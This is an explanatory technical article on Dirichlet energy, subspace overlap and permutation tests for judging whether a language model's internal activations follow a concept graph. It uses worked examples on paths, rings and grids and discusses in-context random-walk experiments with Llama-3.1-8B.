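# Dirichlet energy and spectral alignment scores for testing whether neural representations match a graph

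## How a set of activations can be compared with a graph

Dirichlet energy and spectral alignment scores measure how closely a set of vectors follows the shape of a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, like a subway map. Researchers use these measures to test whether a neural network arranges its internal vectors for a group of concepts in a way that matches the relations among those concepts. For example, the vectors for the twelve months might lie on a ring, or those for a set of places on a grid. The mathematics comes from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvalues of matrices and is decades older than the language models it is now applied to.

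The researcher supplies a concept graph, whose nodes are concepts and whose edges join the concepts the researcher considers related. Every score below measures how well a set of vectors fits one such proposed graph.

### From a network to a table of vectors

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector of up to several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector, computed partly from the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given token after a given layer is an activation. Because the updates depend on earlier tokens, the same word has different activations in different contexts.

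A graph has one node per concept, but a text may mention a concept many times, so researchers usually average a model's activations at one layer over the occurrences of that concept. This average is the class-mean activation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations), average over the latest 50 tokens of a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, use a window of the same length. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, study models that take in video, so they average over the image patches that cover an object and then over time.

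Averaging the activations in each class cancels out variation between single occurrences, but it also hides how large that variation was. Two class means can be far apart even when the individual activations overlap heavily, and a score computed only from the means will not reflect that overlap.

Stacking the means gives a matrix H with n rows, one per concept, and d columns. In these experiments n is often between ten and thirty, but d can be in the thousands, which is too many columns to inspect directly, so researchers usually begin with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first centers the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row. It then finds the direction along which the centered rows vary most, next the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Projecting the centered rows onto one of these directions gives one number per concept. This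 list of n numbers, scaled to length one, is the form of principal component that matters here, because it also assigns a number to each node of a graph whose nodes are the concepts.

### The graph as a matrix

The concepts cold, cool, warm and hot form a four-node path when an edge joins each concept to the next. The path's adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and its degree matrix D has each node's number of edges on the diagonal. The Laplacian is L = D − A.

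```
A =  0  1  0  0      D =  1  0  0  0      L =  1 -1  0  0
     1  0  1  0           0  2  0  0          -1  2 -1  0
     0  1  0  1           0  0  2  0           0 -1  2 -1
     0  0  1  0           0  0  0  1           0  0 -1  1
```

In *La Théorie Spectrale des Graphes*, Gyurek gives the same Laplacian and notes that its rows and columns sum to zero, a property that much of what follows relies on.

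Now assign a number x_i to each node and multiply out xᵀLx. The diagonal of L contributes x_i² once for every edge at node i. The off-diagonal entries contribute −2x_i x_j for every edge between i and j. Sorting the terms by edge leaves x_i² + x_j² − 2x_i x_j for each, which is a square:

xᵀLx = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)²

An activation has d coordinates instead of one. Adding up this expression over all the columns of H gives the Dirichlet energy, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

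tr(HᵀLH) = Σ over edges of ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Suppose the four activations lie on a line, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Swapping the activations for cool and warm changes the positions in graph order to 0, 2, 1, 3 and raises the energy to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The four vectors are the same, and only their assignment to concepts has changed.

Published definitions of Dirichlet energy differ by a factor of two. Lecture slides from Stanford and the paper *Graph Memory* (2026) sum over all ordered pairs of nodes, which counts each edge twice, then multiply by ½ to get xᵀLx. Wang and Gao do the same with weighted edges. Park and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues omit the ½, so their energy is twice the value used here. Park and colleagues' appendix equates the doubled sum with xᵀLx, but this error does not affect their argument because doubling a quantity does not change where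 its minimum occurs. The factor cancels in a ratio whose numerator and denominator both sum over ordered pairs, and it matters only when comparing raw energies from different papers. *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another variant, which divides by the number of nodes and uses a Laplacian rescaled by node degree.

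Dirichlet energy depends on the scale of the activations as well as their arrangement. Doubling every activation quadruples the energy, and shrinking them all toward one point sends it to zero. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* that the growth of vector lengths during training can influence their energy curves. A raw energy means little until it is divided by a measure of the activations' total spread.

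### Energy as variance weighted by eigenvalue

An eigenvector of L is a vector u that L merely rescales: Lu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Because L is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other. For each of them uᵀLu = λ. An eigenvalue is thus the energy of its own eigenvector, the amount by which that pattern of numbers varies along the edges, and it cannot be negative. For the four-node path, in rising order:

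| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector (cold, cool, warm, hot) |
|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| λ₂ ≈ 0.59 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 |
| λ₃ = 2 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 |
| λ₄ ≈ 3.41 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 |

The pattern for λ₂ changes steadily from one end of the path to the other, while the one for λ₄ changes sign at every step. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, called the low eigenvectors, vary most slowly along the edges. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) describes them as capturing the coarsest structure.

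A constant vector has zero energy because it has no differences to square. On a connected graph, only constant vectors have zero energy, as shown in the MMiDS Textbook's *Spectral properties of the Laplacian matrix*. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so neighbors must have equal values, and since a path of edges connects any two nodes, all nodes must have the same value. A graph made of disconnected pieces has one zero eigenvalue per piece. Park and colleagues point out that the zero-energy vectors of such a graph identify the pieces but contain no information about the structure inside them.

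Minegishi and colleagues train a small transformer on two categories of entities with matching internal relations, and draw an edge only between each entity and its counterpart in the other category. With their default of twenty entities, the graph consists of ten separate pairs. Its energy is zero whenever the counterparts in each pair have identical activations, regardless of where the pairs lie relative to one another. A fall in this energy, after accounting for scale, therefore shows that counterparts have moved closer together. Showing that the two categories also share an internal layout requires other evidence, such as the paper's PCA plots.

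Writing L as the sum of λ_k u_k u_kᵀ over all its eigenvectors gives the most useful form of the energy:

tr(HᵀLH) = Σ_k λ_k ‖u_kᵀH‖²

‖u_kᵀH‖² is the amount of variation in the activations that follows pattern k, summed over all d coordinates. Centering H removes the constant pattern but doesn't change the energy, because that pattern's eigenvalue is zero. The remaining amounts add up to the total spread, which is the sum of squared distances of the rows from their average. The energy is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its pattern's eigenvalue. Dividing the energy by the total spread therefore gives an average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of the variation follows each pattern.

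In the example, the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 have a total spread of 5, of which 4.975 lies along the slow pattern u₂ and 0.025 along the jagged pattern u₄. The energy is therefore 0.586 × 4.975 + 3.414 × 0.025 = 3. After the swap, the spread is still 5, but 2.85 lies along u₂ and 2.15 along u₄, so the energy rises to 9.

Individual terms of the Dirichlet energy can move in the opposite direction from the total. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, held the overall size of a language model's activations fixed and tracked the terms separately. The total fell from layer to layer, while the terms for the patterns that vary most slowly across the graph grew.

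### Why low eigenvectors draw the graph

One way to draw a graph is to make its edges as short as possible. Without other constraints, this puts every node at the same point. We can rule that out by requiring the vector of horizontal coordinates to have unit length and be orthogonal to the constant vector. The vector with the least energy is then u₂. The vertical coordinates must meet the same conditions and also be orthogonal to u₂, which gives u₃. *A Spectral Decomposition Framework for Multiscale Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes the whole sequence of eigenvectors this way, with each one being the smoothest pattern orthogonal to all earlier ones.

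The result is the spectral layout, which places node i at the point (u₂(i), u₃(i)). Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe it as an automatic method that usually produces pleasing pictures, though two different nodes may land on the same point. The picture may also look different from the graph one had in mind. Using the values in the table above, cold goes to (0.65, 0.5), cool to (0.27, −0.5), warm to (−0.27, −0.5) and hot to (−0.65, 0.5). The spectral layout of a straight path is a horseshoe, so a horseshoe in a PCA plot of an ordered series is not a sign that its two ends are related.

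Versions of a theorem proved by Park and colleagues and by Wang and Gao connect these layouts to PCA. The theorem applies when H is split into independent patterns of variation and each of the leading patterns must have at least a certain size, with a different minimum for each. The energy of H is the sum of each pattern's squared size multiplied by that pattern's energy. It is therefore lowest when the smoothest pattern has the largest size, the next smoothest has the next largest, and so on. Centering removes the smoothest pattern, which is the constant vector, so PCA returns u₂, u₃ and their successors in order. Without the minimum sizes, the energy would be lowest when all the activations were at a single point. Wang and Gao argue that a model's language training imposes a similar requirement in practice, because a network with collapsed activations could not predict text.

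According to the theorem, activations that minimize the energy have principal components given by the eigenvectors. But a process that never reduced an energy may also produce activations whose principal components look like u₂ and u₃.

When an eigenvalue repeats, the graph determines the subspace spanned by its eigenvectors but not the individual vectors. For example, adding an edge from hot back to cold turns the path into a ring of four, with eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4. One valid pair of eigenvectors for the repeated value 2 is (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. Another is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (−1, 1, 1, −1)/2. Used as coordinates, both pairs place the ring's nodes at the corners of a square, with one square rotated 45 degrees relative to the other. Any other rotation is equally valid, and the pair that software returns depends on its algorithm. The first vectors of these two pairs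 have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, even though both pairs come from the same graph and span the same plane.

This is common in practice because symmetric graphs have repeated eigenvalues. On a square grid, the second and third eigenvalues are equal, so Yang and colleagues could legitimately rotate their predicted layout to line it up with the measured one. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, find the same problem in symmetric trees, where the number of repetitions grows exponentially with depth. They add that noise also mixes eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close but not equal. To deal with this, they compare whole subspaces, and *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of normalized graph Laplacians* (2026) recommends the same for graphs built from sampled data.

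### Three families of score

Dirichlet energy divided by a measure of spread shows whether neighbors are close. Pairs that share an edge affect this ratio directly, while all other pairs affect it only through the measure of spread.

Subspace overlap shows whether the main variation lies in the low eigenvectors. Put the top k principal components of H into the columns of a matrix U and the k lowest nonconstant eigenvectors of L into the columns of V. The overlap is

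(1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²_F

where the subscript F means that one squares every entry of the matrix and adds them up. The result is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and rotating the vectors within either subspace leaves it unchanged. Nava and Wyart use this formula, though their V comes from a predicted matrix of similarities between words and not from a Laplacian. The overlap leaves out how much variance each component has, and also everything beyond the k-th. The activations could put most of their variance into the top k components or rather little, with no effect on the score.

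Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between all pairs of activations with the distances between the same pairs of concepts in a reference layout. Lepori and colleagues correlate straight-line distance between activations with Manhattan distance on the grid, the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Wang and Gao use RSA to test whether activations reflect the distances between objects in a three-dimensional scene. Because RSA needs a reference layout or a rule for distance on the graph, it tests an assumption about distance as well as the graph's edges. For example, Manhattan and straight-line distances on the same grid give different references.

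The path of four shows how much the scores can differ. The last column is the Pearson correlation, with the number of steps along the path as the reference distance.

| Arrangement | Total spread | Energy | Subspace overlap | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a line, in order | 5 | 3 | 0.995 (k = 1) | 1.00 |
| On a line, cool and warm swapped | 5 | 9 | 0.57 (k = 1) | 0.40 |
| Spectral layout (horseshoe) | 2 | 2.59 | 1.00 (k = 2) | 0.67 |

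All three scores are worse after the swap, but they give conflicting results for the horseshoe. Its overlap is perfect by construction, but its distance correlation is only 0.67 because the ends of the path have bent toward each other. Its raw energy and spread are both the lowest in the table, but its energy divided by spread is 1.29, compared with 0.6 for the straight line. Someone who expects a straight line would rank the straight line above the horseshoe, while someone who expects a spectral layout would rank the horseshoe higher, and each could cite a score in support. Whether 0.57 is a good overlap for four nodes depends on what random vectors would give.

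### Three claims that a score may have to support

The scores can directly support the modest claim that the geometry of the activations fits the graph, provided that the result beats a suitable baseline and rival graphs do not fit equally well. This claim concerns only the positions of the activation vectors.

A stronger claim is that a spectral mechanism produced the geometry, meaning that some process drives activations toward the graph's low eigenvectors. Park and colleagues suggest one such mechanism, in which the model internally minimizes energy. Yang and colleagues object that falling energy cannot be the basic cause, because it doesn't explain why a model would reduce energy at all, and because the energy they measure never reaches zero, although zero-energy arrangements are easy to find. They propose instead that attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information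 between tokens, repeatedly averages each concept's vector with those of its graph neighbors. This damps patterns that vary sharply between neighbors faster than patterns that vary slowly. Their proposal is also a spectral mechanism, but the falling energy is a by-product. Both accounts predict low energy and principal components that resemble low eigenvectors, so neither score can distinguish them. Evidence about the process has to come from elsewhere, such as the attention weights or an intervention on them.

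A further claim is that the model uses the geometry. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert otherwise, even if an observer can easily read the information off the activations. Testing for this causal role means changing the activations and observing the output, or giving the model a task that it cannot solve without the structure. Minegishi and colleagues list the lack of stronger causal interventions among the limitations of their work, where several findings about mechanism rest mainly on correlation.

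Whether a model uses a geometric structure is independent of how that structure arose. A model might rely on a ring of months that came directly from the statistics of its training text, without the network computing the eigenvectors of any graph. Nava and Wyart defend a similar position for hierarchies of words. They argue that the geometry is real and may well be useful, but that it arises because related words appear near each other in text, not because it is useful.

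## A sixteen-node ring worked out in numbers

A ring of sixteen nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) also use one in *Belief or Circuitry?*, where they give the language model Llama-3.1-8B random walks on the ring, with an English noun standing for each node. The ring has 16 edges, and every node has two neighbors. Sixteen nodes form 120 pairs, so 104 pairs have no edge.

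Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, equally spaced and in ring order. Every activation is at distance 1 from the center, so the total spread is 16. Neighbors are 2 sin(π/16) ≈ 0.390 apart, which gives a squared distance of 0.152, so the energy over the ring's 16 edges is 16 × 0.152 ≈ 2.44. Dividing energy by spread gives 0.152, which is the ring's smallest nonzero eigenvalue, 2 − 2cos(π/8).

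No arrangement can have a lower ratio, because energy divided by spread is a weighted average of the nonzero eigenvalues. *From Embedding Geometry to Spectral Search* (2026) derives the same minimum from the Courant–Fischer theorem, which describes eigenvalues as minima of this kind of ratio. The circle is not the only arrangement that reaches this minimum. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a ring occurs twice, so the ratio stays at 0.152 if the circle is squashed into an ellipse, or even flattened onto a line, where seven pairs of nodes from opposite sides of the ring land on the same point. Even a perfect energy score therefore cannot show that the activations form an open circle.

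### How raw energy falls without any graph structure

Halving all the activations lowers the circle's energy from 2.44 to 0.61. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) gives an example with two neighboring nodes. Their energy is 4 when their values are 10 and 12, but 0.04 when their values are 1 and 1.2, and someone could mistake that drop for the nodes becoming indistinguishable. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, discuss the same confusion in graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's edges. They show that when the energy is computed from a different Laplacian than the one governing the network, an energy that falls to zero means the vectors have shrunk and does not show that they have aligned with the graph.

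Averaging over more occurrences also lowers the energy. Suppose that all sixteen concepts have the same true mean, so there is no structure, and that the squared distance of a single activation from that mean is 4 on average. If a class mean averages m independent occurrences, its expected squared error is 4/m. The expected squared distance between two such means is 8/m, and the 16 edges contribute 128/m in total. The expected energy is therefore 128 with one occurrence per concept, 12.8 with ten and 2.56 with fifty. With fifty occurrences, noise alone gives an energy close to the perfect circle's 2.44.

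This matters in experiments that lengthen a prompt. Park and colleagues run one prompt starting from each node and average over a 50-token window, or over the whole prompt if it is shorter. For a sixteen-node graph, sixteen prompts of t tokens contain t occurrences of each concept on average, so the number of occurrences being averaged grows with the prompt up to 50 tokens. Over that range, averaging out noise could by itself lower the energy by up to a factor of fifty, though probably by less, since occurrences in the same prompt are not independent. After 50 tokens the number of occurrences stays level, so any further decline in energy cannot come from a growing sample.

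### Three normalizations

The first remedy is to standardize the activations before computing the energy, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Park and colleagues do this in an appendix to rule out the trivial solution in which all nodes have the same vector. They find similar but noisier curves, especially for rings, and attribute the fluctuations to standardization amplifying noise. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would have this effect. If two of 100 coordinates trace the circle and the other 98 contain only noise, with a twentieth of the standard deviation, the noise accounts for 11% of the total variance before standardization and 98% afterwards.

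At the trivial solution, where all activations are identical, the energy after standardization is zero divided by zero, not infinite as Park and colleagues write. If the activations differ only by a little random noise, standardization magnifies that noise and the score is close to that of random vectors.

Lepori and colleagues instead divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of nodes:

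all-pairs score = Σ over edges of ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ over all pairs of ‖h_i − h_j‖²

By a standard identity, the denominator equals n times the total spread, so the score on this ring is energy / (16 × spread). For the perfect circle, the score is 0.152/16 ≈ 0.0095.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues use a third normalization, which weights each node's contribution to the spread by its degree d_i:

degree-weighted score = Σ over edges of ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ_i d_i ‖h_i − h̄‖²

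Here h̄ is the degree-weighted mean of the activations. Every node on the ring has degree 2, so the denominator is twice the spread, and the circle's score is 0.152/2 = 1 − cos(π/8) ≈ 0.076. On a ring of sixteen nodes, the degree-weighted score is always eight times the all-pairs score, so the choice between them changes only the scale. The choice matters more on a 4×4 grid, because the four inner nodes have twice the weight of the corners.

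Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the all-pairs and degree-weighted scores unchanged, but it can change a score that divides by the activations' squared lengths, measured from the origin. With the values 10 and 12, that ratio is 4/244, or about 0.016. Adding 100 to both values reduces it about a hundredfold, although they are still 2 apart.

A shared vector causes a different problem for energies based on the degree-normalized Laplacian, which divides each activation by the square root of its node's degree before taking differences. Bison and Sperduti point out that identical activations then have nonzero energy unless every node has the same degree. Giving every node of a 4×4 grid the same vector of length 10 gives an energy of about 18. On the ring, the degree-normalized energy is the ordinary energy divided by 2. The degree-weighted score of Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoids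 the problem because it puts the degrees only in the denominator.

### What random activations score

A label shuffle keeps the sixteen vectors and the graph but assigns the vectors to nodes at random. Each edge then joins a random pair of vectors, so its expected squared distance is q, the average over all 120 pairs. The expected sum over the 16 edges is 16q, and the sum over all pairs is 120q under every assignment. The mean all-pairs score is therefore 16/120 = 2/15 ≈ 0.133, whatever the vectors are.

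The same argument works for any graph. The chance level of the all-pairs score is the graph's density, the fraction of possible pairs that have an edge. Lepori and colleagues study two grids and two lines, whose densities range from 0.08 to 0.20:

| Graph | Edges / pairs | All-pairs chance level | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 16 | 16 / 120 | 0.133 | 0.0095 |
| Line of 16 | 15 / 120 | 0.125 | 0.0024 |
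| 4×4 grid | 24 / 120 | 0.200 | 0.0366 |
| Line of 25 | 24 / 300 | 0.080 | 0.0006 |
| 5×5 grid | 40 / 300 | 0.133 | 0.0153 |

A score of 0.13 would be well below chance on the 4×4 grid, about at chance on the 5×5 grid and well above chance on the line of 25, so raw scores are not comparable between graphs. The chance level is constant within one graph, so scores on the same graph can be compared as the prompt gets longer. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that the scale of Dirichlet energy depends jointly on the normalization of the features, the graph and the layer.

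Dividing the all-pairs score by the density gives Geary's c, a statistic from 1954 that geographers use to test whether neighboring places have similar values. *The VARIOGRAM Procedure*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistics package, states that the mean of c under random relabeling is exactly 1. Every graph therefore has the same chance level, but the lowest possible c still differs, at 0.071 for the ring and 0.183 for the 4×4 grid.

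The degree-weighted score has a chance level of 16/15 ≈ 1.07 on the ring. It would be exactly 1 if the activations were not centered on their own mean. Centered activations sum to zero, so for any one of them, the other fifteen average to −1/15 times that vector, and a randomly chosen neighbor tends to point very slightly the other way. *Reyes's I* (2025) gives this derivation for vector-valued data, showing that Moran's I, a related statistic that measures how strongly neighbors' deviations from the mean agree, has a mean of −1/(n−1). On a ring, the degree-weighted score is 1 minus Moran's I, so its chance level is 1 + 1/15.

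For random vectors, the degree-weighted score averages about 1.07 on the 4×4 grid, as it does on the ring. The minimum score is 0.218 on the grid and 0.076 on the ring, so a score of 0.22 would be almost the best possible on the grid but nearly three times the minimum on the ring.

With these reference points, we can see how normalization changes the effect of sampling noise. The table uses the earlier example, where the average squared distance between a single activation and its concept's true mean is 4. In one case all the true means coincide, and in the other they lie on the circle of radius 1. The scores are ratios of expected values, which are good approximations when the noise spreads over many coordinates.

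| Occurrences per concept | Energy, noise only | Score, noise only | Energy, circle and noise | Score, circle and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1.07 | 130 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 1.07 | 15.2 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 2.56 | 1.07 | 5.0 | 0.15 |

Normalization keeps the score of pure noise at the chance level however many occurrences are averaged. But if there is a real circle under the noise, averaging more occurrences lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.15 even though the circle does not change. A falling normalized score may therefore mean that the model's representation is becoming more ring-like, or that averaging has reduced the noise in the class means around a fixed ring. Keeping the number of occurrences per concept constant rules out the second possibility.

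Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the degree-weighted score for their ring rises from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens. They interpret this as the geometry changing together with the model's predictions. But a lower score means a better fit, so the fit got slightly worse, by less than the stated uncertainty. Both scores are below the chance level of 1.07, and the later one is about a quarter of the way from chance to the floor.

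This is still compatible with their PCA plots, in which the ring is clearly visible at 1,400 tokens. If 24% of the spread lay on a perfect circle and the other 76% had no relation to the graph, the score would be 0.83. Each of the circle's two directions would have 12% of the spread. If no other direction had more, the circle would appear in the first two principal components, and a plot of those components would leave out the other 76%.

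### Chance overlap between two planes

The chance level for subspace overlap is the average score of a random subspace. Centering removes the component of H's columns along the constant vector, so they lie in a space of n − 1 = 15 dimensions. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) derives the average overlap for random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space, and here D = 15. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects vectors onto the random subspace spanned by U. All directions are equally likely, so the average of P is a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of P is always k, so the multiple is k/D. The overlap with a fixed k-dimensional subspace V is (1/k) tr(P VVᵀ), so its average is (1/k) × (k/D) × k = k/D.

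With D = 15 and k = 2, the chance level is 2/15 ≈ 0.133. Shuffling the labels of any fixed set of activations also gives exactly this value on average, provided the leading components are well defined. This is because averaging P over all relabelings gives a matrix with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Its rows sum to zero, and the only such matrices are multiples of the projection that centers the data.

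The chance overlap equals the ring's density, 2/15, only by coincidence. The density is 2/15 because each node has two neighbors, while the overlap has that value because a plane has two dimensions. On the 4×4 grid, the density is 0.2, but the chance overlap of two planes is still 0.133.

In the previous section, the four-node path with two labels swapped had an overlap of 0.57 for k = 1, which is above the chance level of 1/3. But a four-node path has 12 different labelings, counting a labeling and its reversal as the same, and four of them, or a third, have an overlap of at least 0.57.

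Having few nodes also makes the chance distribution wide, because random planes can easily overlap when there are few dimensions. In 15 dimensions, the overlap of two random planes has a standard deviation of 0.08, more than half its mean, and about one pair in twenty has an overlap above 0.28. With 100 nodes, the mean would be 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.014.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same formula to four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional activation space, where the overlap expected by chance is 4/5120, or 0.00078. An overlap of 0.513 between subspaces for a model's persona in different domains, such as medicine and sports, is about 657 times chance. On the sixteen-node ring, perfect overlap is only 7.5 times chance.

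For the sixteen-node ring, k should be even or 15, because every eigenvalue except 0 and 4 occurs twice. Choosing k = 3 would split the second pair, and the score would then depend on which eigenvector of that pair the software lists first. At k = 15, the overlap is always 1.

### Running a label-shuffle test

To test whether a score is better than chance, one computes it for the true labels, then recomputes it after each of many random shuffles of the labels. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is (1 + k)/1,000, where k is the number of shuffles with energy at least as low as that of the true labels, or with overlap at least as high. For small samples, PySAL's *Global Spatial Autocorrelation with Geary’s C*, a tutorial for a spatial statistics library, recommends this method over formulas that assume a normal distribution. In its example, Airbnb prices in Berlin neighborhoods have a Geary's c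 of 0.34 and a shuffle p-value of 0.001.

One should repeat the whole calculation for each shuffle. On a grid, for example, the denominator of the degree-weighted score changes when vectors move between corners and inner nodes. For RSA, one should reassign the sixteen concepts and then rebuild the distance matrix. Shuffling the 120 distances separately would usually make the p-value too small, because it treats them as independent even though each activation affects fifteen of them.

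The width of the shuffled distribution depends on the activations as well as the graph. SAS's formula for normally distributed values gives Geary's c a standard deviation of 0.22 on this ring when each node has a single random number. The same calculation gives 0.16 for two independent random coordinates and 0.02 for a hundred. If all sixteen activations are equally far from each other, every shuffle has the same score. Activations that vary mainly along one or two directions therefore need a much lower energy to stand out from their shuffles than activations that vary along many.

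As a result, a weak fit can have a tiny p-value. A degree-weighted score of 0.95 would be more than four standard deviations below chance for a hundred random coordinates, but only 12% of the way from chance to the floor. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the representations of different models, proposes reporting an effect size alongside the p-value. Its calibrated score is zero at or below the shuffle test's critical value and one for perfect similarity. With a critical value of 0.28, rescaling linearly between these points turns an overlap of 0.60 on the ring into 0.44.

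Small graphs also limit how low the p-value can go. The path of four has 12 different labelings, so even a perfect fit has a p-value of at least 1/12, or 0.083. A ring of the seven days of the week has 360 labelings, and the ring of sixteen has about 654 billion.

Researchers often measure every layer and report the best one. If a model had 32 independent layers with no relation to the graph, at least one would pass a 5% test 81% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the rate would be lower but still above 5%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by applying the same permutation to every layer and then taking the best score across the shuffled layers, as was done for the real ones. It uses 500 permutations for each pair of models. The equivalent for energy is to take the lowest normalized score across all layers after each shuffle.

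### What rejecting the shuffle leaves open

The shuffle test assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the representations had no relation to the graph. *Chapter 13 Spatial Autocorrelation* calls this exchangeability. Random walks on a grid violate it because they visit the inner nodes twice as often as the corners, and Park and colleagues found that how often a concept appears affects where its activation lies. If frequent concepts had similar activations for that reason alone, neighboring inner nodes would be close together, and the test could reject even if the model had learned nothing about which nodes are adjacent. Shuffling only among nodes of the same degree would control for this. A 4×4 grid has four corners, eight other border nodes and four inner nodes, which still allows about 23 million permutations.

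All nodes on a ring have the same degree, but walks cause another problem because they tend to place neighbors near each other in the text. If activations drift slowly during a prompt, the class means of neighbors will be similar just because the model processed those words at similar times. Neighbor averaging would also lower the score, even if the starting vectors were random. A shuffle breaks all these connections at once, so it cannot show which of them produced the low score.

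The test also does not compare the chosen graph with others. Suppose the activations of the sixteen concepts lie on a straight line, equally spaced and in order. Fifteen of the ring's edges have squared length 1, and the edge that closes the ring has squared length 225. The energy is 240 and the spread is 340, which gives a degree-weighted score of 0.35. Geary's c is 0.33, about three standard deviations below the shuffled mean, so the test would reject chance for the ring even though the activations do not form one. The same activations have a c of 0.022 when scored against a line of sixteen nodes.

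The persona study mentioned above shows that subspace overlaps also need to be compared with alternatives, not only with chance. The overlap for persona was 657 times chance, but the overlap for writing style was higher, at 0.801, and the overlap for topic was 0.455. All three are far above what random subspaces would give, so only comparing them with each other shows whether persona is unusual.

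Adding edges to a graph does not make the test more demanding. In the complete graph every pair of nodes has an edge, so the numerator and denominator of the all-pairs score are the same sum and the score is always 1. This equals the graph's density, which is the chance level. On sixteen nodes the degree-weighted score is always 16/15, also equal to chance. SAS notes that the variance of Geary's c is zero when all weights are equal. Every shuffle gives the same score as the true labels, so no activations can provide evidence for or against the complete graph.

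## Random walks in a prompt: energy falls as Llama reads

Many recent experiments with these scores build on one by Park and colleagues, who asked whether a language model rearranges its activations for familiar words when a prompt gives them new relations. They randomly assigned common words to the nodes of a graph, listed the words visited on a long walk along its edges, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list as a prompt. The prompt never describes the graph, so the model can learn about it only from the order of the words.

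### The graph-tracing task

The main graph is a 4×4 grid of words such as apple, sand, math and opera, with edges between horizontal and vertical neighbors. A random walk starts at one word and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbor, so consecutive words in the prompt are always neighbors on the grid. Park and colleagues also use a ring of ten words and a honeycomb-like hexagonal lattice of thirty. For the ring, they list randomly chosen pairs of neighbors instead of taking a continuous walk, so only the two words within a pair are sure to be adjacent.

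The model's task is to predict a graph neighbor of the latest word. Neuroscientists had already given people a version of this task with images instead of words, and brain scans showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation.

Because the arrangement is random, the ordinary meanings of the words could match the graph only by luck, but they can still interfere with the match. The ten words in Park and colleagues' picture of the ring are all fruits and vegetables. In layer 6 of 32, apple and orange lie close together. Around layer 26 they are nearly opposite each other, which matches their positions on the ring, and this becomes clearer with a longer prompt.

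For the grid, Park and colleagues plot the first two principal components of the class-mean activations at layer 26 after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. At 1,400 tokens, the plot shows a recognizable 4×4 grid, wider in the middle than at the edges. They attribute the distortion to the walk visiting the inner words more often, but Yang and colleagues later traced it to attention, which in their theory weights the graph's edges by how often the walk visits each word.

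### Energy and accuracy as the prompt grows

Park and colleagues measure accuracy by adding up the probabilities the model gives to all valid next words. If the graph were a path apple–car–bird–water and the latest word were car, accuracy would be the probability of apple plus that of bird. A model that spread its probability evenly over the words in the graph would score about 0.20 on the grid or the ring. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, which repeats the grid experiment on the same model, reports an accuracy of about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens.

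On all three graphs, the Dirichlet energy falls to a minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb steeply. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. They find the same order in Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The energy never reaches zero, so the activations have not become identical.

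Although the paper defines the energy without a divisor, its plots show a "normalized" energy and it does not state the normalization. The axes of these plots and of the standardized version in the paper's appendix, both for layers 18 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, have roughly these ranges:

| Graph | Main plots | After standardization |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 0.01–0.05 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.205–0.235 |
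| Hexagonal lattice of 30 | 0.005–0.025 | 0.045–0.065 |

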